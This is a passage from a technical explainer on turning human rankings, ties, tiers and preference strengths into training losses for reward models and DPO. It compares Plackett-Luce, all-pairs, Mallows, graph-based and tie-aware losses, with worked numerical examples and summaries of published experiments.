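With k = 1, only the first choice remains, which gives the single-best loss that Ziegler and colleagues used for their best-of-four judgments. *Beyond Pairwise* gives both versions in DPO form, and the list length can vary from prompt to prompt.

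Stopping early is legitimate under Plackett-Luce because each choice has its own factor in the probability. But it costs precision. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, estimating the score gap between A and C takes about 2.2 times as many single-best choices as full rankings. (This figure and the other precision figures below come from the models' large-sample variances.)

### Splitting into all pairs

The all-pairs loss for the ranking A, B, C is

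Loss = −log P(A over B) − log P(A over C) − log P(B over C)

Each term is correct by itself, because under Plackett-Luce every pair in a full ranking keeps its Bradley-Terry win probability. Adding the terms is the mistake, because it treats the three comparisons as independent. With our weights, the product of the three probabilities is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 50.6%, while the true probability of the ranking is 51.9%. The products for all six rankings add up to only 88.75%. The other 11.25% is the probability that independent comparisons form one of the two cycles, which are impossible in a ranking.

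Statisticians call this kind of product a composite likelihood. Haldar and colleagues argue that it is inherently less efficient than the full likelihood.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the full likelihood with the all-pairs loss, assuming that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the response. They proved that both estimates converge to the true scores as the data grow, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. In their simulations, with lists of four and nine responses and up to 500 samples, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage grew with the length of the list. Their error bound for smaller samples is lower for all pairs, but they think this is probably because their analysis of the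 full likelihood is loose.

For short lists, the all-pairs loss reduces precision only slightly. In the 9-3-1 example, it needs about 5% more rankings to estimate the gap between A and C equally well, and about 10% more for the gap between B and C.

Even if the scores converge, though, the language model isn't guaranteed to be good. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the highest-scoring one remains a poor policy on average, however many comparisons the data contain. Some responses appear so rarely that their scores stay unreliable, and the policy picks those whose scores happen to be too high. They recommend lowering the scores of responses that rarely appear in the data, and they see the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical version of this.

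### How InstructGPT handled its pairs

InstructGPT's reward model used the all-pairs loss. At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, memorizing its training examples and predicting new ones worse. With nine responses per prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass through the shuffled pairs could update the model on the same response eight times.

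"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element and averaged their losses. For a prompt with nine responses, the reward model scored each response once and reused those nine scores across all 36 comparisons. This saved computation and stopped the overfitting, which improved accuracy on new comparisons. Averaging also gave a prompt with nine responses the same total weight as a prompt with four. The loss still assumed that the pairs were independent.

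In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use the fact that, under Plackett-Luce, comparisons with no response in common are independent if we fix the pairs before seeing the ranking. A ranking of four responses thus yields two independent comparisons, such as the first response generated against the second and the third against the fourth. In principle, a list containing many copies of A and B would supply many independent comparisons of A with B. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt that a real person would judge the copies independently, and suspect the benefit is an artifact of the model.

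### Why leaving out pairs can mislead

Training on every pair takes a lot of compute when lists are long, which is a reason to keep only some of them. Keeping only adjacent pairs seems efficient, because A over B and B over C imply A over C. Another common choice is to keep only the best and worst responses. *Beyond Pairwise* cites several academic studies that score many responses with a reward model and train on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

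To see what happens, suppose 260 annotators rank the answers in exactly the proportions that Plackett-Luce predicts for weights of 9, 3 and 1.

| Ranking | Annotators | Adjacent pair containing A and C | Best-and-worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 135 | none | A over C |
| A, C, B | 45 | A over C | A over B |
| B, A, C | 54 | A over C | B over C |
| B, C, A | 6 | C over A | B over A |
| C, A, B | 15 | C over A | C over B |
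| C, B, A | 5 | none | C over A |

A ranks above C in 234 of the full rankings (135 + 45 + 54) and below it in 26, which gives the correct odds of 9 to 1. Among adjacent pairs, A beats C 99 times (45 + 54) and loses 21 times (6 + 15), which gives odds of about 4.7 to 1. Among best-and-worst pairs, A wins 135 times and loses 5 times, which gives odds of 27 to 1.

Using the ranking to decide which comparisons to keep introduces bias, even though each comparison accurately records what an annotator thought. Keeping only adjacent pairs drops the comparison between A and C whenever B falls between them, which discards 135 of A's wins but only 5 of its losses. Keeping only the extremes has the opposite effect, because it retains the comparison between A and C only when they are ranked as far apart as possible.

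A reward model has to fit one set of scores to all the pairs it receives. For the adjacent pairs, the best-fitting weights are about 6.0, 2.6 and 1. The fit is imperfect because the pairwise odds in these data do not obey the product rule, so a careful check could reveal the problem.

The best-and-worst pairs are more misleading because no test on the retained pairs could detect the bias. Their odds are 7.5 to 1 for A over B, 3.6 to 1 for B over C and 27 to 1 for A over C. Since 7.5 × 3.6 = 27, weights of 27, 3.6 and 1 fit the data perfectly. Changing β can't correct the bias because the gaps grow unevenly, by 83% for A over B and 17% for B over C.

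This calculation assumes that the rankings contain Plackett-Luce noise. A reward model ranks the same responses in the same order every time, so its rankings contain no upsets to discard. However, its scores still contain errors, and selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring responses favours those with large errors, so the top response is more likely to be overrated and the bottom one underrated.

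### Which pairs are safe to keep

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, identified which ways of splitting a full ranking into pairwise comparisons are consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true Plackett-Luce scores as the number of rankings grows. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, state the condition that if we compare the response in a given position with any response below it, we must compare it with all of them and give those comparisons equal weight.

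Adjacent pairs and best-and-worst pairs both violate this condition, the first because they compare the winner only with the runner-up and the second because they leave out the middle of the list. The table below gives the odds of A over C that a reward model would learn from our 260 rankings.

| Pairs kept | Meets the condition | Learned odds of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Yes | 9 to 1 |
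| Best against each of the others | Yes | 9 to 1 |
| Best against second | No | 3 to 1 |
| Adjacent pairs | No | 6 to 1 |
| Each of the others against worst | No | 17 to 1 |
| Best against worst | No | 27 to 1 |

The second row shows that single-best choices can be split into pairs without bias. A comes first 180 times and C 20 times, and these odds of 9 to 1 are correct because of IIA. Splitting worst choices the same way, as in the fifth row, overstates the odds. C comes last 189 times and A 11 times, which gives about 17 to 1. The results differ because Plackett-Luce builds a ranking from the best down. If annotators actually worked from the worst up, the fifth row would be unbiased and the second would be biased.

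Choosing pairs at random, without looking at the ranking, is also safe. It wastes data but doesn't favour any outcome.

Khetan and Oh extend the condition to partial rankings. Suppose an annotator reports that a is the best of six items, followed by b, c and d in some unstated order, then e, then f. The exact likelihood adds up the probabilities of every full ranking that fits this report, and the number of such rankings can grow very quickly as lists get longer. Splitting the report into comparisons takes much less computation, but only items that Khetan and Oh call separators can safely be used as winners. A separator is an item for which we know exactly which others are above and which are below, with at least one below. Here the separators are a and e, so the safe comparisons are a against the other five, and e against f. Comparing b with e would introduce bias, even though the annotator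 ranked b above e.

The analysis assumes that the data collector decides in advance which positions the annotator will report, so it doesn't cover annotators who choose how much of the list to rank.

Khetan and Oh also improve the weights. They give each comparison won by the item in position p of a list of K a weight of 1/(K − p), so every winner has the same total weight however many items it beat. In the ranking A, B, C, each of A's two wins has a weight of 1/2 and B's one win has a weight of 1. In our example, this reduces the extra rankings needed from 5% to about 3% for the gap between A and C, and from 10% to under 1% for the gap between B and C. In their simulations, where users ranked the top few of 128 items, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the full likelihood.

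As Khetan and Oh note, inconsistent splitting can have a smaller error than consistent splitting when there are few rankings, because its estimates may vary less from sample to sample. But more data won't remove its bias.

### Weighting pairs by what is at stake

The losses above use only the order of the responses, but many datasets also have a numerical label for each one. LiPO gives the example of two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce treats them identically, although the order in the second list means very little.

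Their 2024 method, LiPO-λ, starts from the all-pairs DPO loss and multiplies each pair's term by a weight. For responses i and j, the weight is

Δ(i, j) = |2^ψ(i) − 2^ψ(j)| × |1/log(1 + τ(i)) − 1/log(1 + τ(j))|

where ψ is the label and τ is the response's position when the model being trained ranks the list. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. For the top and bottom responses, it is about 50 times larger in the first list than in the second. The second factor emphasizes the top of the list, where a swap between first and second place counts almost three times as much as one between second and third. The weight measures how much a standard search-engine metric, discounted cumulative gain, would change if the two responses swapped places.

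In the main experiments, a separate model compared all pairs among eight responses, and each response's label was its average win probability. Human rankings don't provide these probabilities, so LiPO-λ counts each win as 1 and each loss as 0, which gives three ranked responses labels of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The resulting weights depend on the outcome of the ranking, which violates the condition for safe splitting. For our 260 rankings, the weighted odds of A over C are about 11.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Differences between scores are therefore no longer log-odds, though the scores may still rank responses well.

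### A loss based on order alone

*Beyond Pairwise* (October 2025) replaces Plackett-Luce with a Mallows-type model of choice, which Feng and Tang (2022) developed in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* to study customers' preferences. Mallows models assume a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it. A parameter φ between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the probability falls. In their model, the probability that someone chooses a given response from a list is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of responses in that list that the central ranking places above it.

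If the central ranking is A, B, C and φ is 1/3, the Mallows model gives the three responses chances of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 of being chosen from the full list, the same as in our Plackett-Luce example. But when only A and C are compared, Plackett-Luce gives A a 90% chance of winning, while the Mallows model gives it 75%, the same as for A over B, because the better response in any pair has the same advantage however much better it is. Adding B to the list therefore raises the Mallows odds of choosing A over C from 3:1 to 9:1, which violates IIA.

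For a single-best choice, the loss is −log φ times the number of responses that the trained model ranks above the chosen one, leaving out a term that does not depend on that order. This count changes only when scores cross, so it provides no useful gradient, and *Beyond Pairwise* replaces each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. The gradient of the smoothed Mallows loss is largest when two scores are close, whereas DPO's is largest when the model is badly wrong. If the losing response is ahead by 4 points, the DPO gradient is at 98% of its maximum and the Mallows gradient is at 7%. The smaller gradient limits the damage from a wrong label but also slows the correction of a real mistake. The factor −log φ varies by prompt and gives more weight to prompts on which preferences seem more consistent.

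For full rankings, the Mallows loss uses adjacent pairs and gives more weight to those near the top. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model to adjacent pairs gives misleading results, but they suit the Mallows model used here because its definition of distance counts only adjacent disagreements. Whether a way of splitting rankings into pairs is safe therefore depends on the assumed choice model.

Under that definition, an annotator in our example who ranks B first will put C ahead of A three times out of four, even though A is best in the central ranking. Feng and Tang chose this distance partly because it gives simple formulas for choice probabilities, whereas the standard Mallows model requires lengthy computation. They also found that it predicted people's choices of sushi well. Neither the simple formulas nor the sushi result shows that annotators rank chatbot answers this way.

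### Preference graphs

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, represent the responses to a prompt as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Their loss, GraphDPO, treats each response that beats at least one other as the single best choice from a list of itself and the responses it beats, then averages over these choices.

For a full ranking of A over B over C, the lists are "A, B and C" and "B and C", which are the two choices in Plackett-Luce. The GraphDPO loss is then the listwise DPO loss divided by the number of choices. With a single arrow, it is the ordinary DPO loss. GraphDPO gives a new loss only when some responses have no arrow between them, for example when they tie or when two programs pass the same number of tests but not the same tests.

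Splitting a ranking into its full set of pairs keeps every implied comparison, but treating those pairs as independent ignores the dependence between them. Liu and colleagues object that splitting a ranking into independent pairs discards transitivity, which is true only if the split leaves out pairs.

When responses fall into ordered groups, GraphDPO can keep a running total from the bottom group upwards, so computation time grows in proportion to the number of responses. The same loss works for graphs without such groups, but computation time can grow with the square of that number. The experiments, on mathematics and programming, used only ordered groups. If a verified solution is available, GraphDPO can add it as a response ranked above all the worse ones, and give it extra weight early in training, when the model's own answers are mostly wrong.

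When A and B are in the top group and C is below them, GraphDPO uses the pairs A over C and B over C. These are the same pairs that gave odds of 17 to 1 under Plackett-Luce. The bias doesn't necessarily appear when a program checks the answers, because the groups then don't come from noisy choices.

### Separating high ranks from low ranks

Haldar and colleagues (October 2026) propose f-RPO, which uses the rankings to build two collections of responses, one favouring high ranks and one favouring low ranks, without modelling the annotator's choices. Training then increases the f-divergence between the two collections. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are.

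To build the collections, f-RPO picks rank i as the preferred response with probability proportional to K − i, and a lower rank j as its alternative with probability proportional to j − i. With three responses, A is the preferred one two thirds of the time and B one third. The alternative is B in 2/9 of cases and C in 7/9. One version of the loss uses the total variation distance. If r is the DPO score β log[π/π_ref] and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, combining the terms gives

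Loss = ½ × [ −(2/3)·σ(r(A)) − (1/9)·σ(r(B)) + (7/9)·σ(r(C)) ]

The first training step therefore pushes A strongly up, B slightly up and C strongly down, in nearly the same proportions as listwise DPO. After that, the losses differ. This loss uses each score separately instead of comparing scores, so adding a constant to all of them changes it. The zero point therefore matters, and a response scores zero when the trained and reference models give it the same probability. The loss also sets no target for the gap between A and B, since it keeps falling as both rise. Another version, based on a form of KL divergence, sets a finite target for B.

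Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, a better response never scores lower than a worse one. The responses' actual probabilities follow the same order if β is small enough to overcome any contrary preference in the reference model. The proof assumes that every ranking correctly reflects one underlying measure of quality, so it does not cover annotators who disagree. The proof guarantees only the order of the scores, while a Plackett-Luce fit, if its assumptions hold, also recovers how often one response would beat another.

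## Handling ties, tiers and strength of preference

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assign ties zero probability, yet annotators often decline to pick a winner. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found that 29.4% of the votes were ties in one public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. They also found identical scores in 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. A developer can drop such pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, pick a winner at random, or use a model that allows ties.

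### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges cannot perceive very small differences. In their model, a judge compares two noisy impressions, as under Bradley-Terry, but declares a tie if the difference is smaller than a threshold α. With θ = e^α, this gives

P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + θ·w(B)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·w(A)·w(B) / ( [w(A) + θ·w(B)] · [w(B) + θ·w(A)] )

Davidson's 1970 model keeps Luce's choice axiom, so among comparisons with a winner, the odds still equal the ratio of the weights. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

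P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + ν·√(w(A)·w(B))]

P(tie) = ν·√(w(A)·w(B)) / [w(A) + w(B) + ν·√(w(A)·w(B))]

For weights of 3 and 1 and a tie parameter ν of 1, the chance of a tie is 1.73/5.73, or about 30%. Setting θ to 2 makes the Rao-Kupper model comparable, because both models then predict a tie in one third of comparisons between equally good responses. The table shows both models' predictions for the sea salt answers, with weights of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C.

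| Pair | Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rao-Kupper | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| A and B | Davidson | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| A and C | Rao-Kupper | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| A and C | Davidson | 69% | 23% | 8% |

Ties become rare much faster under Rao-Kupper as the gap in quality grows. The choice of model also determines how much harm a developer does by removing the ties and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The true odds of A over B are 3 to 1.

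| Treatment of ties | Learned odds if Rao-Kupper is true | Learned odds if Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4.2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Pick a winner at random | 2.7 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties loses some precision but introduces no bias. Under the Rao-Kupper model, it exaggerates the gap in strength between two items. That model treats a comparison as a tie when the margin falls below a threshold, and the weaker item's wins tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them become ties and are dropped.

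Picking the winners of ties at random shrinks the gap between responses under both models. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the shrinkage for Rao-Kupper and prove that it never divides the odds by more than (1 + θ²)/(2θ), which is 1.25 for θ = 2 and 2.6 for θ = 5. They assume that annotators forced to choose between near-equal responses do so at random, and argue that datasets without a tie option therefore contain this bias. But an annotator who would rather call a tie may still lean one way. If annotators forced to choose always pick the response that seems slightly better to them, the Rao-Kupper model reduces to Bradley-Terry and the bias disappears.

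### Ties in a DPO loss

In both models the probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, so the normalizing constant cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives a loss from each model. Let d be the implied score of the preferred response minus that of the other. For a tie, the subtraction can go in either order.

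| Model | Loss for a win | Loss for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | None |
| Rao-Kupper | −log σ(d − α) | −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1) |
| Davidson | log[1 + e^(−d) + ν·e^(−d/2)] | The loss for a win, plus d/2 − log ν |

Training on a win widens the gap between two responses, and training on a tie pulls it back towards zero. Chen and colleagues set θ = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 2 for Davidson so that equally good responses tie half the time. (They write Davidson's formula with an extra factor of 2, so their value for ν is 1.) If a tied pair has drifted to a gap of 4, the pull is 0.94 under Rao-Kupper and 0.38 under Davidson, where 1 is the strongest push from an ordinary DPO pair. At a gap of zero, where training starts, a tie exerts no pull.

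Their experiments covered translation and summarization and built ties from automatic scores. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the model's translations worse. Training on both kinds of pairs with either tie-aware loss matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone and kept the model closer to the reference model.

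It also changed how the models scored new pairs. After DPO on clear pairs alone, with β at 0.1, the score gaps for new tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, larger than the average gap of 8.2 for clear pairs. The model had near-certain preferences between translations of almost equal quality. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation for tied pairs fell to 1.3 and the average gap for clear pairs fell to 2.9.

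Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO) also uses the Rao-Kupper formulas. Guo and colleagues trained two models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 0% to 30% of them ties, and averaged their scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no ties | 66.24 | 70.75 |
| TODO, no ties | 71.02 | 71.03 |
| TODO, best share of ties | 71.17 (20% ties) | 71.13 (30% ties) |

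Most of TODO's advantage over DPO is present even when the data contain no ties. In that case TODO is DPO with a constant margin α required for every win, and adding ties contributed only 0.10 to 0.15 points. The low DPO score for Mistral without ties is also suspect. It rose to 70.58 when 10% of the pairs were ties, which DPO treated as wins, so the run without ties may have gone badly.

The better evidence for keeping ties comes from human votes. On Chatbot Arena data, including ties raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, where a tie means GPT-4 gave both responses the same score, including ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. The threshold α also has to be chosen carefully, since training on UltraFeedback without ties diverged at α = 0.8.

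Developers also use the Rao-Kupper loss for reward models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies it to generated video, because a plain Bradley-Terry model often leaves a sizeable gap between the scores of tied videos. The paper sets the loss's tie parameter to 5, which implies that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

When an LLM judge supplies the ties, their number depends heavily on the judge. Liu and colleagues used two language models to identify ties among more than 160,000 pairs in an Anthropic dataset; Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553. A model trained with the tie-aware loss on tied pairs alone clearly beat one trained on them with DPO. But the reward gap in every pair starts at zero, so the tie-aware loss gave almost no signal to change the model. The result mainly shows that leaving a model unchanged is better than training it on arbitrary winners.

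### What a tie does not prove

Picking an arbitrary winner in a tied pair can teach a model an irrelevant habit. Guo and colleagues give an example from a version of UltraFeedback in which every pair has a winner, although 12.1% of the pairs have equal scores. In the example, GPT-4 gave 8.5 to both answers, which correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. The main difference is that the "preferred" answer ends with a statement of 95% confidence. DPO makes that answer more probable and the other less probable, so the language model may learn to add confidence statements.

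The opposite mistake is to treat every tie as proof of equal quality. In the earlier spelling example, an annotator might call B a tie with both versions of A because the differences in length and tone are hard to weigh. If ties meant equal scores, the two versions of A would also have equal scores, but almost everyone prefers the corrected one. A tie can also mean that both answers are useless, or that the annotator didn't read them. Offering "both good", "both bad" and "can't compare" as separate options would distinguish these cases.

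Ties are an even weaker guide to the relative ability of two language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of arena votes, 30–40% of them draws. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping that step improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while closeness in rating made almost no difference. These results don't show that the tied answers differed in quality. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France correctly, so a draw can be the right verdict on their answers even though it gives little evidence of their relative ability.

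*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a test based on prompts with several valid answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Correct answers can have different scores, but the test checks that training on those scores would reward correctness more than it rewards one correct answer over another.

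### Three likelihoods for a tier

Suppose an annotator puts A and B in the top tier and C below them, without ordering A and B. At least three methods can turn this record into a likelihood, and they give very different values when the weights are 9, 3 and 1.

| Likelihood | Calculation | Value | Value if B's weight were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the hidden orders | P(A, B, C) + P(B, A, C) | 0.727 | 0.090 |
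| Product of cross-tier pairs | P(A over C) × P(B over C) | 0.675 | 0.082 |
| Set-level choice | (9 + 3) / (9 + 3 + 1) | 0.923 | 0.901 |

The sum over hidden orders assumes that the annotator's judgment is a Plackett-Luce ranking and that the record omits the order of A and B. Under that model, the sum is the exact likelihood if the tier sizes were fixed in advance. The random clocks give a faster way to compute it than adding up the orders. The probability that A's and B's clocks both ring before C's is the integral of (1 − u⁹)(1 − u³) for u from 0 to 1. For a larger tier, the integrand has one such factor per response, with u raised to that response's weight divided by the total weight of everything below the tier. With several tiers, the likelihood is the product of one such integral for each tier except the lowest.

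Multiplying the probabilities of the cross-tier pairs treats the comparisons of A with C and B with C as independent. In a ranking, both comparisons depend on the annotator's same impression of C, so if A beats C, B is more likely to beat C as well. The product leaves out this dependence and is therefore too low. It also leads to the bias described earlier for comparing every other response with the worst one.

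The set-level choice comes from *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024). The method draws one response from the whole list with probability proportional to its weight, and maximizes the chance that this response is in the preferred set. This is the correct likelihood for a weaker statement, that the annotator's favourite is either A or B, and it doesn't require B to beat C. If B's weight fell from three times C's to a tenth of C's, the set-level likelihood would barely change, while the other two would fall sharply.

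There are three ways to choose which two responses form the top tier, and exactly one of them must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. They do when calculated by summing over hidden orders, but the cross-tier products add up to 88.75%. The set-level values add up to 200% because each possible favourite belongs to two of the three possible top tiers.

The gradients differ as well. At the original weights, the exact likelihood pushes B's score up by 0.23 and A's by only 0.05, because B is more likely to fall below C. The set-level loss pushes A up by 0.06 and B by 0.02, so the response that is already ahead gets the larger push. None of the three losses treats A and B as equally good, so a developer who wants to record a tie also needs a tie term, such as Davidson's.

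The set-level objective can still train a good language model. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the top two and bottom two as the sets. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of a fixed model. After adjusting for length, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 49.0% of comparisons, against 40.3% for DPO, but the DPO figure came from an earlier paper. When they ran DPO themselves, on models the developer had not instruction-tuned, the advantage was 1.5 to 1.8 points. They did not compare their method with the exact tier likelihood.

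A weighted version splits the list into preferred and rejected sets at its average score and gives more weight to responses far from that average. Whether a response is preferred therefore depends on the other responses in the list. A response that scores 8 is preferred if the others score 9 and 1, but rejected if they score 10 and 9.

### Putting a number on "much better"

Strength ratings pose a similar problem, because annotators give them as phrases that must be converted to numbers for use in a loss function. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common solutions and proposes a fourth.

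| Method | Loss when the annotator prefers A | Values, from the strongest grade down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 (tried for Llama 2) |
| Weight | −m·log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 (HelpSteer2) |
| Soft label | −p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d) | For example, p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Ordered thresholds | −log[σ(d − lower threshold) − σ(d − upper threshold)] | Learned from the data |

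A small example shows the assumptions behind the fixed numbers. Suppose three annotators prefer A and one prefers B. Without grades, the best-fitting odds are 3 to 1 for A. If the same four votes had grades, each method would produce the following odds.

| Votes | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "A much better", one "B much better" | 40 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Three "A slightly better", one "B much better" | 5.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

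Suppose three annotators slightly prefer answer A and one strongly prefers B. If a strong preference has three times the weight of a slight one, the one dissenter cancels out the majority. A margin increases A's lead, even though the only strong preference is for B. Soft labels treat the strength of one person's preference as a forecast of how many others would agree, but people can agree on a slight preference. Nearly everyone prefers an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, but only slightly. All three methods assume that "much better" means the same thing to every annotator and on every subject.

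An ordered-threshold model divides the scale of score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds together with the scores. With three grades (win, tie and loss) and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2. If the true odds of A over B are 3 to 1, an annotator calls A "much better" 29% of the time, "better" 36% of the time and "much worse" 4% of the time.

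If a developer trains only on the "much better" votes in the same example, the odds of A over B rise from 3:1 to 6.7:1. Developers commonly select data this way. Chen and colleagues report that when Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it kept pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" than the other and discarded pairs of similar responses.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on each of two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. Symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in seven of the twelve comparisons, and no other method won more than two. Learned thresholds also handle annotators who are consistently too generous or too strict. When the researchers shifted labels by one grade, benchmark scores hardly changed. Predicting the grade itself was harder. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the model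 chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

Shared thresholds still assume that all annotators use the grades the same way. If the annotators behind HelpSteer3's multilingual ratings were merely more cautious, for example, a model with one set of thresholds would underestimate the differences in quality between those responses. Afsharrad and colleagues define zero as "approximately equal" or unsure, but zeros in HelpSteer3 come only from averaging, so they can represent disagreement between annotators who each had a preference.

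Other recent designs use degrees of preference. *GFRIEND* (2025) assigns several levels of preference and gives more weight in the DPO loss to pairs that are further apart. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a probabilistic reward model that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

Developers can also create tiers by editing responses. For image tasks, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators who compared two responses, rated them on a seven-point scale, and could then correct inaccuracies in the one they chose. This yields three levels, with the edited response ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta also made pairs by having a language model insert subtle errors into good answers. The original is always labeled as better than its damaged copy, so the labels give no basis for estimating how much better it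 is. Training with a Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap between their scores for as long as it continues.

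## Choosing between pairs and lists

A developer with a fixed labeling budget can buy many pairwise comparisons or fewer, longer rankings. Rankings reduce the reading needed per comparison, but the pairs implied by a ranking carry less information than the same number of pairs judged separately, and longer lists are harder to judge.

### What a ranking is worth

Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6, bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The same ranking implies six pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent. Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, "A over C" follows and adds no information. Six independent comparisons could turn out in 64 ways, 40 of which are impossible in a ranking because they contain a cycle. A ranking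 of nine responses implies 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, and only about one in 189,000 patterns of 36 outcomes is a possible ranking.

Errors in the implied pairs are also correlated. An annotator who misunderstands one response in a list of nine can get all eight pairs that include it wrong.

Bits measure how varied the records can be, not how much they reveal about quality. Shuffling nine responses at random would also produce 18.5 bits per ranking. The last three columns of the table therefore give the number of independent pairwise comparisons that would estimate the scores equally well. The calculation assumes that choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, that the responses are equally good and that the independent comparisons cover all pairs evenly.

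| Responses | Implied pairs | Ceiling in bits | Full ranking, Plackett-Luce loss | Full ranking, all-pairs loss | Single-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

A developer who counts the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 observations overstates the evidence more than threefold. The table also shows that the choice of format matters much more than which of the two losses is used. Switching from the all-pairs loss to Plackett-Luce raises precision by 6% for a list of four, while collecting a full ranking instead of a single-best choice more than doubles it.

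Whether a list is more efficient than a pair depends on how much the annotator has to read. Suppose the prompt is as long as one response and reading takes up all the annotator's time. A pairwise comparison then requires reading three texts. A ranking of four requires reading five and is worth 3.83 comparisons, or 2.3 times as much per text. A single-best choice from four also requires five texts but is worth 1.5 comparisons, which is slightly less per text than a pair. It becomes more efficient than a pair when the prompt takes longer to read than two responses. That is normal in summarization, one of the tasks for which Ziegler and colleagues used single-best choices, because the prompt is a whole article.

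Ranking a list does not save decisions, though. Each comparison of two responses gives at most one bit of information, so sorting four responses by comparing pairs can take five decisions, and sorting nine can take 19. If annotators read quickly but decide slowly, ranking loses most of its advantage over separate pairs.

### Time and agreement with human annotators

For long responses, reading seems to take up most of the annotator's time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked passages in both answers. Each passage they disliked produced another synthetic training pair, so marking passages gave an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. Once an annotator has read two answers carefully,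 asking more about them may therefore be a better use of time than adding a third.

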